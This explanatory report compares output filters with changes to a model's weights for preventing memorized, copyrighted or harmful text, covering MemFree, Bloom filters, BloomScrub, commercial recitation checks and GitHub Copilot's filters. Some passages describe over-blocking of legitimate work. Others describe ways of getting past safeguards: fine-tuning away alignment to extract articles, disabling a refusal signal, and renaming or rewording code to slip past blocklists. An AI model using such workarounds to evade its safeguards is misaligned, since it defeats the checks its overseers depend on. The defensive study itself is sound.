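# Output Filters versus Changes to the Model: Fixing Memorized and Harmful Content in Language Models

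## What needs fixing, and where in the system can it be fixed?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot run on these models, which learn from huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web. Some of what a model learns causes problems when it appears in the model's output. Models have reproduced newspaper articles almost word for word, and they can also reveal private information or explain how to make something dangerous. To prevent this, a developer can put software between the model and the user to catch unwanted text (an output filter). The developer can also change the model by cleaning the text it learns from, training it again, or adjusting it afterwards so that it behaves as though it had never seen the unwanted material (unlearning).

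Which of these will do depends on what sits inside the model, and on what people mean by taking it out.

### Text without a file

A language model consists mainly of weights (also called parameters), often billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in a large network influences the units in the next layer. During training, a program has the model predict the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in many real texts and adjusts the weights that contributed to each wrong prediction.

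To answer a prompt, the computer splits it into tokens and runs them through the model's layers to get a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the end of the text, then the computation repeats, without looking up any documents. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" highest after "once upon a".

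The chance that plain sampling reproduces a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the passage's tokens. Such products shrink fast as the passage gets longer. If each correct token has a probability of 0.5, the model produces a 50-token passage about once in $10^{15}$ tries, but if each has a probability of 0.99, it does so about 60% of the time. When a model readily reproduces a passage, training has pushed the probability of each token that high, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

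AI companies often say that their models learn patterns. Anthropic told a court that its model stores statistical correlations and "not the texts of the training data". Cooper and Grimmelmann respond that a pattern can be arbitrarily specific. For example, one pattern is that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that learns enough patterns like this contains the text of the book.

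A hard disk gives each file its own place and keeps an index, but a language model does neither for the text it memorizes. One weight may contribute to many unrelated outputs and one passage may draw on a great many weights, so nobody can simply find a passage in the model and delete it. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a memorized paragraph as spread over numerous triggers and tangled up with the model's general command of language. The spread is uneven, though. In Pythia, a family of research models, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) locates much of the memorization in the lower layers and in one type of component, the MLP layers. This narrows the search but does not pinpoint where a particular passage is stored.

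### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper, a computer scientist, and Grimmelmann, a law professor, wrote their essay because people in the copyright debate were using "memorization" to mean different things. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, by any means. Regurgitation happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction happens when a user deliberately gets the model to regurgitate.

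Memorization happens during training and is a property of the weights, while regurgitation and extraction happen when somebody uses the model. A passage can therefore be stored in the weights without ever appearing in an output. Cooper and Grimmelmann loosely compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search snippets.

Not everyone accepts that the text is in the model. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and its complaint showed GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that the *Times* might as well sue a toothpick company, since with the right measurements and code you can read any article off a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply, correctly it seems, that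 all the information in the toothpick case comes from the measuring instructions, whereas ChatGPT supplied text that was not in the prompt. They use the same test to reject weak claims of memorization. ChatGPT will repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek* on request, but it repeats an invented version about a diner equally well, so the repetition isn't evidence of memorization.

Short matches prove little either. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum match length as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. He rejects a recent claim that further-trained models can reproduce up to 90% of some books, partly because the count included matches of only five words. However, Cooper and colleagues did extract all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly verbatim, from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone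 can download. Models do not reproduce most of their training text like this. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a worst-case extraction rate of about 9% for the Enron emails in the training data of one small Pythia model. Larger models can store more, however. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) summarizes research that puts storage capacity at a few bits per weight, growing in proportion to model size.

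### One request, from training data to screen

Suppose a user pastes the opening paragraphs of a newspaper article into a chatbot and asks for the rest, much as the *Times* did. The developer would prefer that the chatbot not reproduce the article, and can act to prevent this long before the user types anything.

When assembling the training data, the developer can leave the article out. If the article stays in, deleting repeated copies (deduplication) helps, because repetition makes memorization more likely. The *Times* alleges that OpenAI did roughly the opposite by sampling "higher quality" sources, including *Times* articles, more often during training.

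After training, the article's influence is in the weights. The developer can retrain from scratch without the article, but this is often prohibitively expensive. Unlearning tries to get a similar result by altering the existing weights. In refusal training, the developer instead trains the model further on examples in which it declines certain requests.

Once a request arrives, an input filter can reject it before it reaches the model. Most chatbots also add a system prompt, which contains developer instructions that the user does not normally see and can include an instruction not to reproduce published articles. During generation, software can lower the probabilities of particular tokens before the sampling procedure picks one. Finally, an output filter checks the generated text, either by comparing strings with a reference collection or by using a second model to judge the content. It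 then blocks, cuts or changes what it catches.

| Where it acts | Fix | Changes the weights? | Removes or suppresses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving the passage out | Yes, from the start | Leaves nothing to remove, if every copy is gone |
| Training data | Deduplication | Yes, from the start | Makes memorization less likely |
| Weights | Retraining without the passage | Yes | Removes |
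| Weights | Unlearning | Usually | Often aims at removal, often only suppresses |
| Weights | Refusal training | Yes | Suppresses |
| Prompt | Input filter, system prompt | No | Suppresses |
| Generation | Lowering token probabilities | No | Suppresses |
| Output | Output filter | No | Suppresses |

Fixes that don't change the model's weights work only when whoever runs the model applies them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the developer's filters and instructions.

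### A change to the weights can still be suppression

Removal means making the weights what they would have been had training never included the content. Suppression means making the content less likely to appear, whether or not it remains in the weights. Filters can only suppress content, but a change to the weights may only suppress it too. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, sort the methods by what they are meant to do. They list training a model to answer "I don't know" under suppression, even though this training can update every weight in the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", finds that the word is also applied to methods that leave the weights unchanged and amount to external filters.

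Refusal training shows the difference. It is a form of alignment, which is further training that steers a model toward preferred behavior. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a close relative of refusal training. They trained GPT2-medium, a small early model, on pairs of texts to prefer the less toxic one. Its output became less toxic, yet the capabilities from its original training were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and a simple intervention brought the toxicity back.

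*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding across 26 models, most of them much newer. The researchers asked the models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Whenever a model refused, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers at that moment. On the most sensitive questions, these withheld answers matched real survey responses slightly better than the answers the models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). In one model, OLMo-32B, the refusal rate rose from 9% to 36% over successive stages of training, but the accuracy of its answers did not fall. Disabling the internal signal for refusal produced the answer. The researchers liken this kind of training to "a learned output filter". The evidence is limited because there were only 29 of the most sensitive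 questions, and the average gap did not hold up on a broader set of 222.

The same thing happens with memorized text. Cooper recounts an experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used OpenAI's public service for customizing ChatGPT to train the model a little further, to undo its alignment. The model then produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its original training that its alignment had kept it from producing.

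Refusal training seems to do more than gate harmful responses. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) presents evidence that alignment also reorganizes the weights, making some of those critical for harmful responses separable from those behind harmless abilities. That could make it easier to remove the harmful capability later with a more targeted change, but it does not mean that alignment has already removed it.

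### Why deletion is the wrong picture

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, makes the fullest argument against treating unlearning as a general solution. It begins by contrasting models with databases. A database administrator can find a record and delete it. To remove a document from a model, the developer can delete it from the training data and train a new model, but the deletion takes place in the data and can only remove things that exist there as separate items.

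Their running example is Spiderman. Suppose a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data and retrains the model. The new model may still draw him, because pictures of people in Halloween costumes remain in the data and the model generalizes. Also deleting comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue and the human form might work, but the model would lose a great deal that nobody wanted to remove. A real image generator, CommonCanvas, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, yet it can still produce a recognizable Mickey Mouse, apparently because the training data include people's personal photographs, some perhaps from Disney World.

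So removal gives no guarantee about outputs. A user can also put the missing information back by including it in the prompt. Suppression has limits too. A filter that blocks Spiderman needs some way of recognizing him, so the system still contains information about him even if the model does not. A filter broad enough to catch every version of him will also block parodies and other superheroes in similar colors. No filter can control what people do with text that looks innocent. Bogen and colleagues still think suppression can be worthwhile, because in many cases interested parties really care about the output, and reasonable efforts may be all that the law should ask for.

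The Spiderman argument is more convincing for concepts than for long passages. A model can produce a cartoon mouse by generalizing, but it is very unlikely to produce 300 words of a particular article that way, so a match of that length is good evidence of memorization. Removing every copy and every long quotation from the training data should keep the model from reproducing the passage, but finding every copy is hard.

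### A passage, a person or an ability

Where to fix the problem therefore depends largely on what the developer wants to keep out of the output. A song lyric or a block of code has definite wording, so a filter can check outputs against it and the developer can leave it out when retraining. Even then, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that a person who asks a model to stop reproducing a song does not know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token collection enable the model to reproduce it.

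Facts about a person are harder to identify. A phone number is far shorter than 37 words, and a medical condition can appear in any wording. The model may not even have memorized the fact. Bogen and colleagues describe a case in which a user types in someone's address and demographic details, and the model infers that person's state of health from what it has learned about similar people. Deleting that person's records would not prevent this. A person who objects to the use of their data without consent may not care about outputs, in which case a filter would not address their complaint.

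A harmful ability or tendency has no fixed wording and often no identifiable source. Bogen and colleagues note that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, yet deleting high-school chemistry would be absurd. A user who already has a dangerous recipe can also paste it in and ask for help with the difficult steps, and a model may be able to explain them even if the recipe was never in its training data.

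## How does an output filter recognise text it should block?

To catch copied lyrics or code, an output filter needs a record of the text it should block, supplied by the operator (whoever runs the model for users). The filter compares each output with that record.

### Word lists and whole-answer checks

The simplest method is a blocklist, where the operator lists words, names or phrases and the software searches every output for them. If it finds one, it withholds the answer or masks the listed words. Google offers Gemini customers a keyword list like this as part of a data-protection service, and Google Cloud warns of over-blocking and added delay. Blocklists over-block because they ignore context. For example, blocking one person's name also blocks mentions of everyone who shares it. Someone also has to think of every entry in advance, which is feasible for slurs or a handful of names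 but not for the contents of a library.

When the text to block is a known collection, such as the training data, the filter can compare outputs with it. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) call the most direct version retroactive censoring. The model writes a complete answer, and the filter searches the training data for it. If the filter finds a match, it discards the answer and reruns the model with a different random seed until an answer passes. The researchers presume that GitHub Copilot's filter, which blocks suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code, works roughly this way, though GitHub has not published the mechanism.

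Rerunning the model after the filter blocks an answer helps least with the passages the model has memorized best. If the model reproduces a passage in 60% of attempts, three attempts in a row will all reproduce it about 22% of the time. If the software always picks the most probable token, every attempt produces the same text and the user never gets an answer. The filter can also be too lenient if it searches the source only for the whole answer as one string, because an answer that copies several sentences and then departs from the source will pass.

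### MemFree checks every token

Ippolito and colleagues designed MemFree decoding to avoid both problems. It runs during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Before the model outputs a token, the software checks whether that token and the ones just before it form an n-gram from the training data. If they do, it sets the token's probability to zero and picks another.

Suppose n is 4, counting each word as a token and ignoring punctuation, and the collection contains the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The model has written "It was the", and the most probable next word is "best". The software blocks "best" because "It was the best" is in the book. If the next candidates are "worst" and "age", it blocks them too, because Dickens used both after the same three words. It allows a word he didn't use there, such as "finest". The model can then continue with "of times it", because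 each new four-word string includes "finest". The software blocks "was" as the next word, because "of times it was" is in the book.

The software only has to check the n-gram that ends in the proposed token, because the earlier ones have already passed. It never has to restart the answer, and it works with any sampling method. However, after one substitution, the next n − 1 tokens can follow the copied passage without being blocked. With n = 10, the model may therefore need to change only one token in ten, which can leave the passage easy to recognize. MemFree also needs the model's token probabilities, so a company that uses a model through a service that returns only text can't use it, but can still check whole answers.

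### How a Bloom filter makes the check fast

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every generated token is impractical. MemFree therefore uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that Burton Bloom published in 1970 for testing whether an item is in a set.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at first, with k hash functions. A hash function is a formula that turns any string into a number that looks random but is always the same for a given string. To add an n-gram, the software runs it through each hash function, which gives k positions in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To look up an n-gram, it computes the same k positions. If any of those bits is 0, the software never added the n-gram. If all of them are 1, it probably did, but other n-grams may have set the same bits.

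The bits never return to 0, so the filter has no false negatives: it will always flag an n-gram that the operator added. It does produce false positives, at a rate that the operator chooses by making the row longer or shorter. With N n-grams in a row of m bits, a fraction of about $e^{-kN/m}$ of the bits are still 0, so the false-positive rate is

$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kN/m}\right)^k$$

This is lowest when half the bits are 1, which happens at $k = (m/N)\ln 2$. Substituting that value and solving for the size gives

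$$m = \frac{-N \ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

For a billion n-grams and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives about 9.6 billion bits, or 1.2 gigabytes. The best number of hash functions is 6.6, which rounds up to the 7 that Ippolito and colleagues used. N-gram length does not appear in the formula because the filter stores bits, not text.

The researchers applied this to the Pile, a public training dataset of about 800 gigabytes. A filter for every distinct 10-gram would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Repeated text is the most likely to be memorized, so they kept only repeated 10-grams, which cut the filter to 1.6 gigabytes. At a 1% error rate, filters of these sizes hold about 34 billion and 1.3 billion 10-grams. One processor core could do 10,000 lookups in 50 milliseconds.

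The researchers then tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, by prompting with 50 tokens from a training passage and generating the next 50. The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the 30,000 test passages verbatim without the filter and four with it. All four appeared fewer than ten times in the Pile, and the filter included only 10-grams that appeared at least ten times. The filter changed fewer than five tokens in most continuations.

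### Why a 1% error rate is too high

The software checks every token, so with a 1% error rate, an original answer of 500 tokens will set off about five false alarms on average. The chance that it sets off none is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If one hit were enough to block an answer, the filter would block more than 99% of original answers of this length. MemFree replaces one token per false alarm instead of blocking the whole answer, but five arbitrary substitutions could still break a program or corrupt a table of figures.

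The effect seems to show up in the researchers' own measurements. They counted how many reference answers from standard language tests contained a 10-gram that the filter would flag. For summaries of scientific papers, the figure was 86.8%, which they attributed to the Pile probably containing the source documents. But the filter flagged only 1.38% of the individual 10-grams in these summaries. It would flag about 1% by chance, so roughly seven in ten of the hits were probably false alarms.

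Cutting the filter's error rate from 1% to about 0.002% per lookup takes a little more than twice the memory, 2.8 gigabytes per billion n-grams instead of 1.2. At the lower rate, the chance of any false alarm in 500 tokens is about 1%. The operator can also reduce false alarms by acting only on a run of overlapping hits. If false alarms are independent, ten in a row at 1% each will practically never happen.

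### How long should a match be?

With a small n, the filter blocks phrases that nobody owns. Ippolito and colleagues chose n = 10, which they describe as very conservative. Their filter stops the model from writing "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", and it flagged the title of *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* and the names of several American statutes. Among summaries of US legislation, 88.6% contained at least one flagged 10-gram. The filter flagged 3% of the 10-grams in these summaries, so chance explains only about a third of the flags.

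Counting in tokens also makes the filter stricter in some languages than in others. GPT-Neo's vocabulary comes from English, so its tokenizer splits words in other languages into more tokens, and ten tokens may cover only a few words. In one Russian test, the filter flagged 42.9% of all 10-grams, compared with 4.7% in the English version.

With a large n, the filter misses shorter copies. At n = 50, a 49-token copy passes, and so does every phone number. Longer n-grams can also take more memory, because a collection usually contains more distinct long strings than short ones. Ippolito and colleagues did not calculate a best value for n. They found the objective unclear and chose 10 by looking at what the filter blocked. They suggest that an operator who finds this too strict could raise n or exclude sources that are acceptable to copy from, such as Wikipedia and legal documents.

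### What the reference collection leaves out

The filter can only find text that somebody put into it, whatever n and error rate the operator chooses. Storing only repeated strings saved nearly 39 gigabytes, but it also left out text that appears only once in the training data, such as a private letter or a leaked medical record, which a model can still memorize.

Adding private text to the filter is also awkward, because the operator has to know which passages are private and have a copy of them. A Bloom filter contains no readable text, which limits the damage if it leaks, but anyone who can query it can test guesses at a phone number until one produces a hit. Google and Microsoft instead run separate detectors that look for kinds of personal information rather than known strings.

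Many operators also run models that someone else trained, so they don't have the training data. Ippolito and colleagues used GPT-Neo because they could not apply MemFree to GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, whose training sets are not public. An operator without the training data has to build a substitute collection from the works it can obtain. A developer that does have the data still lacks a list of who objects to which text being copied.

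Some newer designs replace the list of strings with a second model. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) pairs a risky model, which may have been trained on protected works, with a safe model that was not, and uses the safe model to steer what the risky one generates. This still requires knowing which works to keep out of the safe model's training data. An earlier method, CP-Fuse, doesn't require this knowledge, but it needs two models trained on datasets with no items in common.

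### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon check

Going by the companies' descriptions, the match checks in commercial services differ more in how they handle a match than in how they find one.

| Service | What it looks for | Length of match | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | Web pages and existing code | Quotation "at length" | A citation, or an answer that stops |
| Microsoft, text | Lyrics, news, recipes, selected web content | Over 11 words of lyrics; over 200 characters of news or web content; 40 characters or more of a recipe's creative text | A flagged answer, or a blocked one |
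| Microsoft, code | Code from public GitHub repositories | No figure given | An example source and license, or a blocked answer |
| Amazon Q Developer | Publicly available code | "Similar" code | The suggestion with its source and license, or no suggestion |

Google calls its check a recitation check, and customers cannot adjust it. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the service stops generating when it detects a potential recitation and gives RECITATION as the reason. A blocked answer comes back empty, and the model receives no feedback to help it avoid the match on a second attempt. In other cases the user sees the quotation with a citation. For code, Google Cloud says the citation may name an open-source license, and programmers can choose a setting that withholds matching code.

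A recitation check can also block quotations that users are entitled to. On Google's developer forum, a developer named Daniel described getting empty responses, with RECITATION as the reason, while using Gemini on legal documents. He asked whether putting much of a document in the prompt makes them more likely. This is one person's account, but the problem is plausible because a string comparison on the output doesn't show whether the words came from the model's weights or from a document in the prompt.

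Microsoft's protected-material detection uses a narrower collection than its name suggests. The "selected web content" consists of a single site, webmd.com, and Microsoft warns that its index of code stops at April 6, 2023, so the check cannot recognise code published since then. The check also does more than compare strings. Microsoft's rules cover text that is "substantially similar" to a news article as well as exact copies, and they prohibit instructions for getting around a paywall, which no list of copyrighted passages would catch. Owners can ask Microsoft to add texts they want protected.

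A company that builds on Microsoft's service chooses between two modes. In filter mode, the service blocks matching text. In annotate mode, it lets the answer through with a flag, which for code can include an example link to a repository and its license, according to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*. If the user receives the answer all at once, a blocked answer usually arrives empty. If the words appear as the model generates them, the user keeps whatever came before the match. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or takes too long, the service delivers the answer unfiltered with an error message. Companies that rely on the filter have to check for that message.

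Amazon puts more weight on attribution. When its programming assistant Q Developer suggests code that resembles public code, the programmer can see the source and license, and most editors keep a log. AWS's *Using code references* says this feature is on by default in most editors and an employer can turn off such suggestions for everyone. In Lambda, an Amazon service for running small programs, Q Developer cannot show references, so it leaves out suggestions that resemble public code.

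Amazon is now moving Q Developer plugin users to a successor, Kiro. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support* says that support will end on April 30, 2027. Kiro reverses the default for references. Its *Code references* page, updated in August 2026, says that programmers must turn on a setting that allows Kiro "to generate code with references". The wording suggests that Kiro withholds matching code until they do.

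Attribution suits open-source code, because many licenses allow copying if the copier names the author and keeps the license. It helps much less with a newspaper article, whose publisher may object to the copy with or without a link. A citation also doesn't prove where the text came from, because when the same text appears on several pages, Google tries to cite a popular one, which may not be where the text first appeared and may carry a different license.

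### Rewriting the match

A filter can also keep the answer and change the copied part. Reversed Context-Aware Decoding (R-CAD), for example, does this during generation. It retrieves a protected passage that resembles the prompt and computes the model's token scores twice, with and without the passage in the model's context. It then lowers the scores of tokens that the passage makes more likely. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on copyright protection, notes that the repeated scoring takes a lot of computation. R-CAD can also garble the text, producing strings such as "inicalsculatedayd" in the middle of a sentence.

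*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes BloomScrub, which checks an answer once it is complete. It ignores differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals, and looks up every 25-character string of the answer in a Bloom filter. It joins neighboring hits into one long quotation. If the longest quotation reaches the operator's limit, BloomScrub sends the answer to a second model with a list of the quotations to reword. It then checks the new version, repeating the process up to a fixed number of times. If a long quotation still remains, it can refuse to answer.

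To test this, the researchers further trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 28,000 *New York Times* articles and another on 10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They gave each model the first 200 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the original. The table shows the longest stretch of original text, in characters, that appeared in any continuation.

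| Method | *New York Times* | CNN and *Daily Mail* |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 |
| System prompt against copying | 542 | 575 |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |

The system prompt did not shorten the longest copied passage in one collection, and in the other that passage was longer with the prompt. Without protection, around 20% of answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters from somewhere in the collection, and BloomScrub reduced this to 0.1% or less. When the researchers did not give the second model the list of phrases to change, the share of *Times* answers with a quotation over 50 characters rose from 10.9% to 16.8%.

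Many of the quotations that survived were names, such as "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long and would not be improved by rewording. With refusals switched on and the limit at 50 characters, no long quotation gets through, but the system refuses about 11% of the *Times* answers and 6% of the others, including some in which the only long quotation is a name.

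Zhang and colleagues report that BloomScrub preserves the quality of the information, which is mostly true of the *Times* articles. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, BloomScrub reduced the scores a language model gave the answers, from 2.8 to 2.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original and from 2.9 to 2.5 for avoiding invented content. MemFree reduced each score by only 0.1. The models' accuracy on factual questions about the articles barely changed under BloomScrub. Each round of rewriting generates the answer again, and a stricter limit needs more rounds. The user has to wait for every round to finish, because BloomScrub cannot show an answer word by word while it may still need rewriting.

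BloomScrub works with any model that returns text because it doesn't need token probabilities. Its guarantee covers verbatim quotations from its reference collection, and the researchers leave paraphrase as an open problem. Their test also favored the method in one way, since the Bloom filter contained the same articles they had just trained the models on, leaving no gaps in the reference collection.

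## What happened when GitHub Copilot was patched with word lists and match filters?

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot suggests the next lines as a programmer types, using a model trained on billions of lines of public code. GitHub has since tried three fixes that leave the model's weights unchanged: a blocklist, a filter that hides copied code, and a label that shows where else the code appears.

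### How often did Copilot recite code?

Before the release, nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work, and a GitHub engineer checked whether the suggestions they received contained copied code. The study covered 453,780 Python suggestions over 396 "user weeks", which are calendar weeks in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

A program first compared the suggestions with the training data and kept those that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with it. Brackets and punctuation marks counted as words, but spaces and line breaks did not. An average line of code has ten such words, so the threshold was about six lines. Code that the programmer had already typed counted toward the run, since Copilot might have suggested that too. The program kept 473 suggestions, about one in a thousand, and the engineer sorted them by hand.

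| What the flagged suggestions were | Number |
|---|---|
| Near-repeats of another flagged suggestion | 288 |
| Repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and conventional ways of doing a common task | 144 |
| Recitations, with specific overlap in code or comments | 41 |

That is one recitation every ten user weeks (the 95% confidence interval is 7 to 13 weeks), or one in about 11,000 suggestions. This is rare for one programmer, but if a million people used Copilot as these employees did, they would get roughly 100,000 recitations a week. The estimate is rough, because the employees may not be typical and some wrote Python only part of the time. The sorting also took judgment, though the developers who helped with it were unsure about fewer than 10% of cases.

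Copilot mostly recited code that many people had already copied. Training used each file only once, so the model trained on a snippet often only if it appeared in many files. All 41 recitations matched at least ten files, and 35 matched more than a hundred. In one case Copilot suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, an open-source license that appeared in the training data more than 700,000 times.

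Recitations also clustered near the start of files. A nearly empty file gives the model little to distinguish it from thousands of others, so the model is most likely to suggest the most common continuation. Further down, the file contains the programmer's own names and functions, which make a new suggestion more likely. After the trial, GitHub changed Copilot to require a minimum amount of content in the file, which would have prevented some of the flagged suggestions without any filter.

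The engineer concluded that Copilot should show programmers when a suggestion is a quotation and where it comes from. GitHub took two years to release this feature and relied on blocking in the meantime.

### The list of 1,170 words

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that Copilot came with a hidden blocklist. GitHub had stored each entry as a hash so that nobody could simply read the list. The hash function starts from a fixed number, and for each character it multiplies the running total by 33, combines the result with the character's numeric code, and keeps 32 bits.

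The formula can't be run backwards to recover a word with certainty, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result is on the list. *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021) added the formula to John the Ripper, a password-guessing program. A 32-bit hash has about 4.3 billion possible values, so if the formula spreads strings evenly over them, a random string has about a one in 3.7 million chance of matching one of 1,170 entries. A match with an ordinary dictionary word is therefore very probably right, but trying billions of random strings will produce many false matches.

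The software checked both what the programmer typed and what the model suggested. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list went beyond offensive terms to words such as "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "not a very sophisticated approach" and thought some entries seemed intended more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

One entry unrelated to offensive language was "q rsqrt", the name of a function in the video game Quake III that quickly approximates one divided by the square root of a number. Soon after Copilot's release, a programmer had shown it reproducing the function, including the original comments. Dolan-Gavitt's program also includes the name, without the space, among its test strings.

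With the function's name blocked, anyone who types it gets no suggestion, so the most obvious prompt for extracting the code no longer works. However, the name appears only in the function's first line. If a programmer gives the function another name and the model recites the rest, the filter won't catch it. The block covers only this one function, and it also hinders people who have a legitimate reason to use the name, such as those maintaining a game that calls the function.

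Users later complained about blocked words common in ordinary programs. In a GitHub community thread, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, one user reported that completion stopped in code containing "gender" or "sex", and called this a bug because GitHub had not documented it. Another worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic categories in the data. A third suggested prefixing a word with "x_" to get around such problems. These reports don't establish that the 2021 list was the cause, although a blocklist would produce this behavior.

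GitHub also had a filter that detected email addresses by their format instead of by particular words. It blocked addresses "in standard formats", according to a GitHub description quoted by excors (2022), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, in *Not trained on MS closed source*. GitHub conceded that users could still get the model to produce personal data. GitHub says Copilot Chat, a later product that answers questions in conversation, may now scan both prompts and responses for harmful content.

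### Hiding the match

In June 2022 GitHub gave programmers the option of hiding Copilot suggestions that match public code. According to GitHub's description from that year, recorded by Ippolito and colleagues, the filter checks each suggestion and the code around it for matches or near matches of about 150 characters in public code on GitHub. If it finds one, it hides the suggestion.

The comparison ignores whitespace, so different indentation doesn't hide a copy. It also includes the surrounding code, because otherwise Copilot could reproduce a long passage in short pieces that each fall below the limit. But Ippolito and colleagues got reworded code past the filter.

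The match filter is a good fix for accidental copying, given how little it requires. GitHub didn't have to retrain anything, and it allows only 10 to 20 milliseconds for a search across billions of files. The code that Copilot is most likely to reproduce by accident is also the easiest to find in an index, because it appears in so many places. Unlike a blocklist, the filter can also catch a copied function that nobody has complained about.

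Most matches are not worth hiding. In the 2021 study, the engineer estimated that only about 17% of the matches the program found would be recitations. A filter that hid every match would have hidden about five unremarkable suggestions for each recitation. That study used a threshold of 60 words, so the ratio may be different at 150 characters, but a string comparison can't distinguish distinctive code from conventional code at any threshold.

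GitHub's *Preview* of its plans for 2023 gives an example from React, a popular toolkit for building web pages:

`const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`

Thousands of files contain this line because it is the conventional way to start a React program. At 65 characters, it is too short to trigger the filter alone, but it could if the code around it is equally conventional. Hiding it would protect nobody, and the programmer would have to type it out.

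### Labeling the match

In August 2023 GitHub began testing code referencing, which lets programmers either keep hiding matches or allow them and see which repositories (shared code projects) contain the same code and under what licenses. *It's Weird that it Knows What I Want* (2023), a study of novice programmers using Copilot, had suggested that such tools should either signal matches or hide those that don't meet the user's license criteria.

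When Copilot labels matching code with its source, a programmer can credit the source, install the original library instead of copying part of it, or decide against using the code. Blocking the match removes these options and doesn't help an author who would have been happy with a credit. The loss of license notices matters to some authors and is among the complaints in *Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit that programmers brought over Copilot. GitHub points out that people also copy without credit. It cites research finding that up to 11% of Java repositories may contain code resembling answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow, mostly without attribution.

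This is a reasonable argument for labels, but it doesn't measure what programmers do with them, and much depends on whether programmers look at them. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot logs a match for a suggestion in the editor only after the programmer accepts the suggestion. In JetBrains editors, GitHub tells programmers to open a log file and search it for "Public Code References", which many will presumably never do. Copilot Chat puts a notice with the answer, which is much harder to miss.

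The information can also be hard to act on. GitHub's sample log for FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's exercise, lists one matching file under the GPL-3.0 license and another for which the software could identify no license. The GPL can require people who distribute a program containing the code to release their own source code, so it matters which file is treated as the original. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* suggests using the date someone added the code to find an authoritative source.

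### What the filter covers now

Copilot still makes the 150-character comparison. According to GitHub, matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. The index leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it can miss recent code and can point to files that no longer exist. Copilot doesn't check code the programmer wrote or suggestions the programmer has altered.

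The setting has two values, Allow and Block, and an employer's choice overrides the employee's. GitHub says Block hides matches "in most GitHub Copilot products". The exceptions are agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting a few lines.

| Product | When the setting is Block | References to matching code |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions in the editor | Hides matches | If allowed, in a log after acceptance |
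| Copilot Chat | Hides matches | If allowed, with the answer |
| Cloud agent, which works on a task unattended | May output matches | In the session log |
| Copilot CLI, an agent for the command line | May output matches | Not among the products GitHub lists as having them |
| Spark, which builds whole web apps | May output matches | None |

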